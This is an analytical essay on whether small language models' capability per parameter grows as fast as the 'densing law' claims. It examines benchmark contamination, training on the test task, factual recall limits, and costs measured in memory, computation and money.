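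Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best scores that open models reach with a given amount of pre-training computation. These limits stayed mostly stable over time on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, but later models exceeded the earlier limits on the hardest level of MATH and on a test of instruction following. With the size held at 13B parameters, however, the best attainable MMLU-Pro score more than tripled. Much of the growth per parameter on MMLU-Pro therefore seems to come from using more computation to train each parameter, which is a real gain for anyone who runs the model.

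Preparation can still have a large effect on density. On MMLU, the older models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study began to beat guessing at about 10^22 training operations, roughly the computation used to train Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10^20, roughly the computation used for Pythia 410M. All the Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their computation differs only because their sizes differ. Practice therefore cut the size needed to beat guessing by a factor of 17, a reduction that would take 14 months at the published rate. This is an extreme case, since effective sizes are least reliable when scores are just above guessing.

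For stronger models, the effect is probably smaller. With the invented constants, raising a score of 60% by 7.3 points doubles a model's effective size. The journal version's line rises by 7.4 doublings between February 2023 and April 2025. If one of those doublings came from practice on the test task, the doubling time without it would be about 4.1 months instead of 3.5. If two did, the doubling time would be 4.8 months. The correction could be larger because the line follows the densest models, which may have had more practice than the average newer model.

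This source of growth is also limited. The newer models in the study gained little from further practice, so developers can't keep raising scores this way once their models are familiar with a format. They would have to repeat the practice for each new type of test.

Many comparisons of small models use tuned versions, which have the same problem. Among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K. The shared fine-tuning reduced these leads to 0.1 and 2.7 points. The researchers suggest that developers of early chat models mostly tried to please users, whereas later developers also tuned their models for benchmarks.

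### Do models remember leaked questions?

Contamination is a separate problem, and small models may be less affected by it than one would expect. In *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?* (2025), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues put benchmark questions into the training data of models with up to 1.6B parameters. When they used Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, even a little leakage inflated the scores. But when they trained on more than five times as much text, models could forget questions they had seen 144 times. Further training of OLMo-7B, an open model, gave similar results.

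The threshold of five times Chinchilla's ratio is about 100 training tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, far into the range where models forget leaked questions. Llama-3.1-405B was trained on about as much text in total, but that was fewer than 40 tokens per parameter. By this measure, leaked questions should inflate the scores of large models more than those of small ones. But Bordt and colleagues used at most 40 billion training tokens, so only their models with 400 million parameters or fewer can have reached the threshold. Their evidence for larger models comes from the OLMo-7B experiment and an estimate of how fast models forget.

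That estimate uses weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The models forgot questions faster than expected from weight decay alone. Bordt and colleagues conclude that many large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data from the start of their training. A benchmark that leaked into a late stage, such as the second part of Qwen3's pre-training, could still raise the final score, because the model has had less time to forget it.

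Schaeffer and colleagues found stronger effects. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters, and added between 1 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test questions and solutions to the training data. Up to 10 copies hardly changed the number of problems the models solved. At around 100 copies the scores rose sharply, and the most contaminated models solved nearly everything. But even a single copy gave nearly all the models a lower loss on MATH than the fitted scaling law predicts for unlimited training on clean data.

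The same number of leaked copies reduced the loss by a larger factor in larger models, even though the copies made up a smaller share of their training text. But larger models also lost the benefit more easily when Schaeffer and colleagues extended the training with fresh text. The extra text began to raise the loss on MATH when the data contained about 32 copies in the 34-million-parameter models, but only one copy in the 93-million-parameter models.

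*The Contamination Paradox* explains why leaked test questions can matter a lot in one experiment and hardly at all in another. How much of a test a model memorizes depends on its number of parameters and on how much memorizing the test lowers its training loss, which in turn depends on the leaked text's share of the training data. For Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model, 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of the training tokens. MATH would have to appear more than 200,000 times to make up the same share of 15 trillion tokens. Larger models can probably memorize a test that makes up a much smaller share, but a few accidental copies early in a long training run are unlikely to matter much.

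Accidental leakage of test questions probably doesn't make small models look unusually good. A small model has less capacity to memorize a test than a large one, and if both train on the same amount of text, the same number of leaked copies makes up the same small share of it. The large model would therefore probably gain more from the same leaked questions and become harder to match. Contamination could still inflate the growth of density if newer models saw more leaked questions than older ones, or if developers put such questions into small models' training data late in the run.

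Rewording the problems or changing only the numbers is a fairly easy way to check for this kind of memorization. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this, their contaminated models again solved almost none of the problems. Their uncontaminated models solved almost none either, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would also learn some mathematics from leaked solutions.

### The rerun on MMLU-CF

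Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that some models are over-optimized for benchmarks and have inflated scores. They also describe mixing instruction data into pre-training as contamination. They cite an earlier version of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' paper for this, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the test task there as a separate problem from contamination. As a solution, Xiao and colleagues proposed using newly constructed tests.

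The journal version reportedly repeats the calculation on MMLU-CF, a replacement for MMLU that is meant to be free of contamination, and finds that the exponential trend fits about as well as before or better. A good fit shows that density also grew steadily on the new test, which is evidence that leaked MMLU questions don't explain the whole trend. But it doesn't show how fast density grew, because a trend with a doubling time of seven months can fit its data as closely as one with a doubling time of 3.5 months. Tsinghua University's account of the article gives only the overall doubling time of 3.5 months. Without a separate figure for MMLU-CF, one can't tell how much of the growth on MMLU came from leaked questions.

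A better fit could also come from harder questions. In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that more than 40 models scored clearly lower on the new test than on MMLU, and that their rankings changed. An appendix shows that the steps taken against contamination also made the questions harder, so the lower scores don't measure contamination alone. A harder test also keeps the best models away from the flat top of the reference curve, which could make the densities less noisy and the line fit better even without any contamination.

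MMLU-CF can't remove the effect of training on the test task, because it is still a multiple-choice exam. A model that has practised on thousands of multiple-choice questions keeps its advantage when the questions are new. This happened on GPQA and MuSR, which the model-sharing company Hugging Face chose for its 2024 leaderboard partly because it believed models had not yet seen them. At equal computation, newer models still scored higher than older ones on both tests, but the lead disappeared once every model had practised on other multiple-choice questions.

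Researchers could deal with this more directly by calculating density with the cloze format for MMLU, in which newer models had no significant lead at equal computation. Alternatively, they could fine-tune every model, including the reference models, on the same practice material before testing it. Fine-tuning the 56 models took Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, far less than training even one modern 8B model from scratch takes. A doubling time from either method would show how much of the published rate depends on familiarity with the test format.

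### Are small models weaker on new questions?

If preparation explains much of the growth, a small model that matches an older, larger one on a familiar benchmark should fall behind it on new questions of the same kind. A larger drop in points wouldn't prove this, because equal drops can reflect different losses in effective size. With the invented constants, falling from 80% to 70% reduces effective size eightfold, but falling from 65% to 55% reduces it only 2.4-fold. One would need to calculate each model's effective size on the new test with a new reference curve and check whether the small models had lost more effective size.

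The closest evidence comes from the LessWrong analysis, which found that open models have a longer lag on private benchmarks. But it covers open models of any size, so it can't show whether small ones fall further behind than large ones.

The evidence from recent mathematics problems is less worrying. Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, by checking whether models gained an extra advantage on its problems once the problems were public. The estimated advantage was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Leaked problems are therefore unlikely to explain most of the recent progress in mathematics, although the test can't rule out a modest effect. It also doesn't measure the effect of practice on similar competition problems, which developers can buy, collect or generate in large numbers.

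## Does factual knowledge fit into fewer parameters as fast as reasoning does?

A model can calculate 17 × 24 without having memorized the answer, but it can't calculate the year a particular university opened. Unless it can look the year up, it must have stored it in its parameters during training. Each parameter holds a limited amount of information, so recalling a given number of facts requires a minimum number of parameters. The number needed for skills such as arithmetic may be able to fall much further, because a better method can do the same work with fewer parameters. If so, capability per parameter should grow more slowly on tests of facts than on tests of reasoning.

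### How many facts fit in a model?

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities and takes about 9 bits, since 2^9 = 512. The minimum size follows from this:

parameters ≥ facts × bits per fact / bits stored per parameter

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites two commonly used estimates of how many bits a model stores per parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and found that they stored about 2. Morris and colleagues used a different method and found about 3.6.

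A 3B model could therefore store 6 to 10.8 billion bits, enough for 670 million to 1.2 billion founding years. If each answer is instead one of a million equally likely names, it takes 20 bits, and the model could store 300 to 540 million such facts.

Real models hold far fewer facts, because they also need parameters for language and reasoning and a fact must appear many times in training to be learned. Xingyu Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 1,000B parameters and 100 passes over the data to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database. They found that capacity grows in proportion to parameter count, so a 3B model trained in the same way would hold about 0.3% of those facts.

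Storage per parameter can't keep doubling for long either. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that a model with 8-bit parameters can't hold more than about 8 bits in each. Going from 2 bits to 8 takes two doublings, which would take seven months at the densing law's rate.

Factual recall per parameter can still improve despite this limit. Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out skills and those that handle language. If better training makes skills and language more compact, it frees room for facts. But if facts take up a third of a model, the room for them could at most triple, even if everything else shrank to nothing. That is a gain of 1.6 doublings, and it can happen only once.

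### A test of obscure facts

Li published a test of this argument in April 2026 and has since revised it. Most of its 1,400 questions are about computer scientists or about universities, museums, places and similar subjects in Wikidata. Li left out questions that a model could answer by applying a rule. He used six models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third-smallest model, Qwen3 32B, answers it correctly and the next smaller one, Qwen2.5 7B, doesn't. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six could answer.

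The table shows the percentage of each tier that five open models answered correctly. Qwen3.5 9B reasoned at length before answering.

| Tier | Example | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V3 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 95 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | Composer of the Enigma Variations | 88 | 96 | 95 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 31 | 61 | 68 | 68 | 96 |
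| 4 | First year of the journal *Cancer* | 7 | 36 | 28 | 34 | 89 |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 2 | 12 | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 23 |
| 7 | Country of the mountain Tadekho Hill | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | | 32 | 44 | 44 | 47 | 69 |

The average over the seven tiers is a model's overall score. Across 93 open models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li fitted this line, with N as the total number of parameters in billions:

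score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log10(N)

A typical 10B model therefore scores about 40% and a typical 100B model about 56%. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores, although Li first excluded models that refused to answer unusually often or that later training had damaged.

The line is straight partly because of how the test was designed. Each landmark model is roughly 4 to 15 times as large as the one before it, and each tier counts equally, so a model gains about one tier each time its size grows by that much. The tiers also depend on which questions a few particular models get wrong, and four of those models are from Alibaba. The year of the Battle of Hastings is well known, but it is in the third tier, which by Li's rule means that Qwen2.5 7B got it wrong.

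In the hardest tiers, some correct answers are probably lucky guesses. SmolLM2-360M, a tiny model from Hugging Face, got 18% of the seventh tier right, slightly more than GPT-5.

### The effect of the release date

To see whether newer models recall more facts at the same size, Li added the release date to the formula:

score = β0 + β1 × log10(N) + β2 × months

He fitted it to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The coefficient β2, the monthly gain at constant size, was +0.0013, or 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. If density had doubled every 3.5 months on these questions, β2 would have been +0.0129, about ten times as high.

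The doubling time is the gain from doubling a model's size divided by the monthly gain. In this fit, β1 is 0.149, so doubling the size adds 0.149 × log10(2), or about 4.5 points. That gives a doubling time of about 34 months at 0.13 points a month, and about 14 months at 0.33, the upper end of the interval. The lower end is negative, which would mean that recall per parameter is slowly falling.

A doubling time of 3.5 months would have cut the parameters needed for a given score by a factor of about 600 over the 32 months that the models cover. Li's central estimate implies a factor of slightly less than 2, and the upper end of his interval implies a factor of about 5.

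One objection is that newer models may store more facts than their scores indicate. Li scores a refusal no higher than a wrong answer, and some developers have trained their models to decline when unsure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the fifth tier's questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Both models are closed, so the fit excludes them, but open models may have changed in the same direction.

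However, refusals are unlikely to explain the whole difference. They would have had to lower the average score by more than a point every month, or nearly 40 points over the period, to offset growth at the densing law's rate. Li's first version scored answers differently, subtracting a point for each wrong one, which favours cautious models. It still found a coefficient close to zero (−0.0010, with an interval from −0.0031 to +0.0008).

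### What the critics accepted

Benjamin and Lawrence reran the first version's analysis and published a harsh critique of how Li produced it. Li wrote that a model's score on a tier could be negative if it gave many wrong answers, but his code raised negative scores to zero. This helped small models, which guess wrongly more often. With negative scores kept, models under 1B parameters averaged about −0.39 instead of 0.05, and size accounted for 82% of the variation instead of 92%.

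They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers. One question asks which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer is Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

Correcting these problems greatly reduced Li's estimates of the size of closed models, but the result about release dates held. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the fit with separate terms for each developer and each model family, without reasoning versions, and without the open models that Li had used to set the tiers. In every fit, the monthly gain was within 0.4 points of zero. Even a gain of 0.4 points would mean a doubling time of about 11 months. They conclude that open models of a given size did not get better at recalling rare facts between 2023 and April 2026.

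In a reply to *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Li wrote that he had made the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days, without any review. He agreed that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revision removes 89 ambiguous questions and drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the disputed rule irrelevant.

The revision still has errors. For example, it estimates from factual recall that Nvidia's Nemotron-70B has about 490B parameters, but its results table gives 86B. Scores for individual models therefore deserve some caution. The result about release dates is more reliable, because people who distrusted the paper tried to refute it and couldn't.

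### Does it refute the densing law?

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* calls this result a "falsification" of the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence, who are suspicious of the law for other reasons, disagree. They point out that the law was never meant to cover factual recall, so Li has shown only that it fails on his questions.

Xiao and colleagues measured density on MMLU, MATH, BBH and two programming benchmarks, while Li chose questions that are hard to compress. Slow growth on his questions seems to limit how widely the law applies, but it doesn't show that density grew slowly on mathematics or programming.

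Li's own comparison with other benchmarks supports this. He collected developers' published scores and estimated the monthly gain at constant size for each test:

| Test | Models | Gain per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Doubling a model's size adds a different number of points on each test, so the gains aren't rates per parameter. For MMLU-Pro, the difference between Qwen2.5 14B and 32B suggests about 5.5 points per doubling, which gives a doubling time of roughly 7 months. Results on SimpleQA agree with those on Li's own questions, but ten models are too few to establish much about a trend.

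MMLU comes between the two extremes, as one would expect from an exam that requires both facts and reasoning. That mix may also explain why Alibaba's base models improved much more slowly on MMLU than on MATH. Better training can teach a small model to reason through a physics problem, but the model still won't have room for every detail of law or medicine.

### The best models for their size

Another mismatch is that the densing law describes the highest density any model has reached, while Li's fit describes the average model. If many weak models come out at the same time, average recall could stay flat while the best models improve quickly.

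Li's table of individual results allows a rough check. Each row below compares an older model that scored well for its size with a newer one. The last column shows the rise in score predicted by the densing law's rate, after allowing for the difference in size.

| Older model | Newer model | Scores | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Apr 2024) | Qwen3.5 9B (Mar 2026) | 43.8, 44.1 | 0.3 | 30 |
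| Mixtral 8x7B, 47B (Dec 2023) | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (early 2026) | 53.3, 54.8 | 1.5 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B (Apr 2024) | Qwen3-Next 80B (Sept 2025) | 57.0, 56.4 | −0.6 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V3, 671B (Dec 2024) | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284B (by May 2026) | 68.8, 74.8 | 6.0 | 16 |

Below 100B parameters, the best models of 2025 and 2026 recall hardly more than the best of 2023 and 2024. Mistral's Ministral 8B scores highest among models of 7B to 9B, at 45.9%. Mistral has used that name for two generations, and Li's table doesn't show which one he tested, but either way the score is only two points above Llama 3 8B's.

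DeepSeek V4 Flash is the exception, scoring higher than DeepSeek V3 with less than half as many parameters. By Li's fitted line, its score is typical of a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, 5.4 times its real size, while DeepSeek V3 is almost exactly on the line. The difference between them would be about 2.5 doublings in 17 months, or one every 7 months.

Mixtral 8x22B, from April 2024, was already 1.5 times as good as its size would suggest. Measured from that model, the doubling time is about 13 months. Both rates are slower than the densing law's, and both depend on a single new model. DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro scored 60% without long reasoning and 77% with it, so scores for this generation can depend heavily on the reasoning setting.

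Still, V4 Flash is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the storage argument. If earlier models had already filled their capacity with the facts that Li tests, a model less than half the size couldn't have recalled more of them. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Flash on text that repeats such facts more often. Li found that popular facts are recalled by more models. Across 78 questions about subjects with an English Wikipedia page, page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly.

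Developers may also have chosen to use their models' capacity for things other than obscure facts. A commenter on *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* doubts that training on very obscure facts is worthwhile. The flat trend could then reflect developers' priorities as well as how much the parameters can hold. Li's data can't separate the two explanations, because they don't show how much of a model's capacity is in use.

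### Small models and facts

The gap between skills and facts is clear in individual small models. Phi-3-mini, for example, beat GPT-3.5 on school mathematics but scored far lower on TriviaQA. Microsoft's researchers attributed the lower score to the small model's limited capacity for facts.

Li's results agree with them. Phi-3-mini has 3.8B parameters but scored 28.9%, about the same as a typical 2B model. Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 2.6B parameters, matched Phi-3-mini on the four easier tiers, although Phi-3-mini scores almost 20 points higher on MMLU. Anyone comparing their MMLU scores would expect Phi-3-mini to know far more.

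Microsoft's training method doesn't always have this effect. The later Phi-4, which has 15B parameters, scored 43.2%, about average for its size.

Google's Gemma models show the same gap between progress in reasoning and progress in factual knowledge. Without long reasoning, Gemma 4 31B scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, up from Gemma 3's 10 a year earlier. On Li's questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 47.0% and Gemma 3 27B scored 46.5%. The difference in size alone would account for that half-point.

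Alibaba's small models improved on Li's test from 34.4% for Qwen2.5 7B to 44.1% for Qwen3.5 9B, more than the difference in size explains. But Qwen2.5 7B was well below average for its size, and the newer model benefited from long reasoning. By March 2026, Alibaba's small models had only caught up with Meta's Llama 3 8B from two years earlier.

Two of the methods that raised scores on reasoning tests do little for facts:

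- **Long reasoning** raised scores on Li's questions by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without it. That is worth about half a doubling in size. It helped most in the third and fourth tiers and not at all in the seventh, so it probably helps a model retrieve facts that it has half learned. Reasoning training added 11 to 19 points on GPQA Diamond.
- **Distillation** gave almost nothing in the one case that is easy to compare. DeepSeek trained Llama 3.3 70B on text written by its 671B model R1. The resulting model scored 57.2%, compared with 56.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and 70.3% for R1. The student learned to reason like its teacher without picking up many of the teacher's facts, perhaps because the training text seldom mentioned them.

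Search is a more promising remedy, and Microsoft suggested it for Phi-3-mini. A model doesn't need to store a fact such as a founding year if it can find and read the right page, and small models have become much better at reading. With long reasoning, Qwen3.5 4B scores more than twice as high as Llama-3.1-405B on questions about long documents. Search doesn't increase the number of facts in the parameters, so Li excluded search-assisted scores from his SimpleQA comparison.

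To use search well, a model also has to detect when it lacks a fact, because otherwise it may invent an answer instead of looking it up. Some small models are bad at this. When Google's smaller Gemma models didn't correctly answer a question in Li's three hardest tiers, 89% to 97% of their responses were wrong answers and the rest were admissions of ignorance.

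## How do the rates change when cost is counted in memory, computation or money?

The cost of running a model depends on memory, computation and electricity, and only indirectly on the number of parameters. For a dense model that answers briefly, halving the number of parameters roughly halves all three, so running costs fall almost in proportion as density grows. The link between parameters and running costs is much weaker for mixture-of-experts models, quantized models and models that reason at length, and many of the small models that set records in 2025 and 2026 belong to at least one of these groups.

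### Total or active parameters

Alibaba released Qwen3 30B-A3B and Qwen3 32B on the same day in April 2025. The two models store almost the same number of parameters, but 30B-A3B uses about a tenth of them for each token. The table gives their scores with reasoning turned on, as collected by Epoch AI, along with those of the dense 14B model from the same series.

| Model | Total | Active | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Intelligence Index |
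|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 31B | 3B | 62 | 78 | 42 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33B | 33B | 66.8 | 79.8 | 44 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15B | 15B | 60 | 77 | 45 |

Qwen3 30B-A3B is a little worse than the dense Qwen3 32B model on every measure and about as good as the 14B model. If an equally good dense model needs 15B parameters, then 30B-A3B has half the capability per parameter of the dense Qwen3 models when we count all 30B parameters it stores, and five times as much when we count only the 3B it uses for each token. The two results differ by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, which is about a year of growth at the densing law's rate.

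The choice between counting total and active parameters matters most when a comparison starts with a dense model and ends with a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, and Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has almost the same total size, scored well above that seven months later. The number of total parameters needed to reach 47% therefore hardly fell, while the number of active parameters needed halved at least once every 2.1 months. Comparing two models with the same design avoids this discrepancy. Alibaba's July 2025 update of 30B-A3B kept the same size and scored 9 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 11 points higher on the Intelligence Index, which is an improvement by either count.

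Whether total or active parameters better predict a model's abilities depends on the ability. Total parameters better predict factual recall. Among mixture-of-experts models, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* finds that total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores on obscure facts, while active parameters explain 41%. According to Benjamin and Lawrence, the figures in the paper's first version were 79% and 51%, so total parameters were the better predictor in both versions.

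Reasoning depends more on active parameters than factual recall does. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) trained series of models that differed in their total and active parameters. Adding experts while keeping the number used per token constant continued to lower the pre-training loss, but beyond a certain size the models got worse at school maths problems. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned more accurately. Performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, didn't depend on active parameters in this way.

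A mixture-of-experts model can therefore know about as much as a large dense model but reason more like a smaller one. No single parameter count describes both abilities, so a density calculated from a mix of tests will look too high or too low whichever count is used.

How much a low active count saves also depends on how many requests the model handles at once. A laptop serving one person reads only the active weights for each token. On a server handling many requests at once, different tokens use different experts, so the chip may have to read most of the model's weights.

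### Memory in bytes

A model with fewer parameters saves memory only if each parameter takes up the same space as in the larger model. Gemma 4 31B has about a quarter of gpt-oss-120B's total parameters and scored higher on the Intelligence Index. But at 16 bits per parameter, Gemma takes 62 gigabytes, about as much as gpt-oss-120B takes at 4 bits. When both models use 4 bits, Gemma's weights take only about 17 gigabytes.

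Quantization has made memory requirements fall faster than parameter counts, but it can't keep doing so. Going from 16 bits to the usual 4-bit formats shrinks the weights 3.7-fold, or 1.9 halvings. If someone ran models at 16 bits in February 2023 and at 4 bits in April 2025, the parameters needed for a fixed score would have halved 7.4 times in between at the densing law's rate. The memory needed would have halved 9.3 times, or once every 2.8 months instead of every 3.5. The 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash goes almost one halving further, which leaves very few bits to remove.

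The loss in quality seems small compared with the memory saved. The Hugging Face post on laptops puts the loss at one to three points on the Intelligence Index for a 4-bit version. In the Qwen3.5 series, the 2B model scored 16 and the 9B model 32, so doubling the size added about 8 points. Losing one to three points is therefore equivalent to using a model 1.1 to 1.3 times smaller, while the 4-bit version reduces memory use by a factor of 3.7.

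That estimate is an average over many tests, and the loss may differ between reasoning, programming and tool use. Long tasks are the most obvious concern, because small errors add up. If a quantized model gets each step right 98% of the time instead of 99%, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake falls from 61% to 36%. A one-point loss on short questions could therefore become a much larger loss when a model works on its own.

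Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that, on their chat and reasoning questions, a larger model quantized to 4 bits gave more accuracy per watt than a smaller one at higher precision. Each step down in precision cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5.

Quantization saves energy by moving less data. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling the hardware costs of machine learning, explains that quantization reduces how much a chip reads from memory but not how many operations it performs. A model generating text for one user spends most of its time reading weights, so quantization speeds it up a lot. A server that handles many users at once is more often limited by arithmetic and gains less. Pruning scattered individual weights saves storage but doesn't speed up the computation. To speed it up, developers have to remove weights in regular patterns that the hardware supports.

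Memory use also falls more slowly than parameter count because the weights take up only part of the memory. In Epoch AI's estimate for a 27B model at 4 bits, the weights take 13.6 of 22.2 GiB, so halving them would lower the total by 31%. With 20,000 tokens of reasoning in the cache, halving the weights would lower the total by only about 22%.

Consumer hardware has also improved, but more slowly than density. Xiao and colleagues combine their growth rate for density with an estimate that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 2.1 years, and conclude that the effective size of the largest model a chip can run doubles every 88 days. What fits on a chip depends on memory rather than computing power, but using memory growth instead hardly changes the result. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the memory of local accelerators grew about 126-fold from 2012 to 2025,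 or doubled every 22 months. Combined with a density that doubles every 3.5 months, that gives a doubling time of about 92 days for effective model size.

### Computation per answer

*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) gives the computation a model needs to generate one token:

operations per token = 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × context length × attention width

The first term counts one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers. For a mixture-of-experts model, only active parameters count. The second term is the cost of looking back at the text so far. It is small for short texts, so a common approximation for a whole answer is:

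operations per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore uses as much computation per answer if it writes ten times as many tokens. Tenfold differences in token counts are common. The table applies the formula to the token counts that Artificial Analysis recorded when it ran its Intelligence Index.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens generated | Operations |
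|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, with reasoning | 4.7B | 240 million | 2.3 × 10^18 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, the largest of the series | 17B | 86 million | 2.9 × 10^18 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, no long reasoning | 27B | 25 million | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no long reasoning | 31B | 7.1 million | 0.4 × 10^18 |

Qwen3.5 4B has less than a sixth of the parameters of Gemma 4 31B, but it used five times as much computation because it wrote 34 times as many tokens. A model with a tenth of Gemma's parameters would have used 3.4 times as much computation as Gemma if it wrote as many tokens as Qwen3.5 4B. Gemma 4 31B scored 32 on the index in this mode, the same as Qwen3.5 9B. To reach that score with no more computation than Gemma, the 9B model would have to write no more than about 24 million tokens, a tenth as many as the 4B model wrote.

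The small model's higher capability per parameter doesn't make its answers cheaper. It can still be the better choice, because it fits on a phone or a cheap graphics card and many everyday questions don't need long reasoning.

The approximation also understates the computation used by small models that reason at length, because it leaves out the second term, which grows with the length of the context. The largest of Xiao and colleagues' reference models has 828 million parameters, 36 layers and an attention width of 1,536. Its first term is about 1.7 billion operations per token, and its second adds about 110,000 for every token already in the context, so the two are equal at a context of about 15,000 tokens. Over an answer of 20,000 tokens, the second term adds two-thirds to the computation. For the 0.1B reference model, the terms are equal at about 7,700 tokens, because the second term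 shrinks more slowly than the parameter count as models get smaller. Newer attention designs can reduce the second term.

The computation-based density that Xiao and colleagues propose would take all this into account:

density = effective inference computation / actual inference computation

The numerator would be the computation a reference model needs to get the same score. They leave this calculation to future work. It would be harder than the existing one because the reference models would also have to reason, and each score could come from a larger model that answers briefly or a smaller one that writes more. It would therefore require finding the combination of model size and output length that uses the least computation for each score.

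Capability per unit of computation could grow at quite a different rate from capability per parameter. Suppose the parameters needed for a given score fall 11-fold in a year, as the densing law predicts, while the number of tokens per answer triples. The computation per answer then falls only 3.7-fold, so it halves every 6.4 months, while the number of parameters halves every 3.5 months.

Two later measures come close to the proposal. Yuan and colleagues' information capacity corrects for mixture-of-experts designs but not for long answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' accuracy per joule accounts for answer length because it divides accuracy by the energy used to produce the whole answer. However, it also depends on the chip, and it doesn't convert scores into the cost of an equally good reference model.

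### Published rates compared

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the price of running a benchmark at a given score falls. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, informally estimated how fast the training computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls. The table compares these rates with the densing law. A factor of 3 means that the amount needed falls to a third in a year or, in the last two rows, that efficiency triples in a year.

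| Quantity | Yearly factor | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters for a fixed score (densing law) | 11 | Feb 2023 – Apr 2025 | Line through the record densities of open base models |
| Training computation (Epoch AI) | about 3, later about 6 | 2012–2023 for the lower figure | Lower figure: scaling formula that includes publication dates |
| Training computation (MIRI researcher) | 16–60 | 2023–2025 | Least computation used to reach each level of the Intelligence Index |
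| Price of a benchmark run at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5–10 | Apr 2024 – Oct 2025 | Regression on the cheapest models for each score |
| The same for open models, without hardware gains | about 3 | Apr 2024 – Oct 2025 | As above, divided by the fall in hardware prices |
| Price per token of models better than GPT-3.5 (Xiao and colleagues) | 25–29 | Dec 2022 – Aug 2024 | Cheapest model at each date |
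| Accuracy per watt (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 2.3 | 2023–2025 | Best local model on the best local chip of each year |
| Accuracy per joule (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 4–9 | 2023–2025 | As above |

### Why training computation has its own rate

Training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens, so for a fixed score:

yearly fall in training computation = yearly fall in parameters / yearly growth in training tokens

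With overtraining, capability per parameter rises faster than capability per unit of training computation. Llama 3 8B, for example, matched Llama 2 70B with almost nine times fewer parameters but about the same training computation.

By this reasoning, training computation should fall more slowly than parameter count. Epoch AI's estimates of 3 and 6 times a year are below the densing law's 11 for parameter count, but the MIRI researcher's estimate of 16 to 60 is above it. For that range and the densing law to describe the same models, the number of training tokens would have had to fall by 1.5 to 5.5 times a year, but developers were training small models on more and more text.

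The estimates probably differ because they cover different kinds of progress. The densing law covers base models, and Epoch AI's lower figure covers only how well models predict text. The MIRI researcher's estimate uses the Intelligence Index, on which models gain a lot from tuning, distillation and reasoning training. That estimate also leaves out the computation used to train a distilled model's teacher and the extra tokens that a reasoning model writes for each answer.

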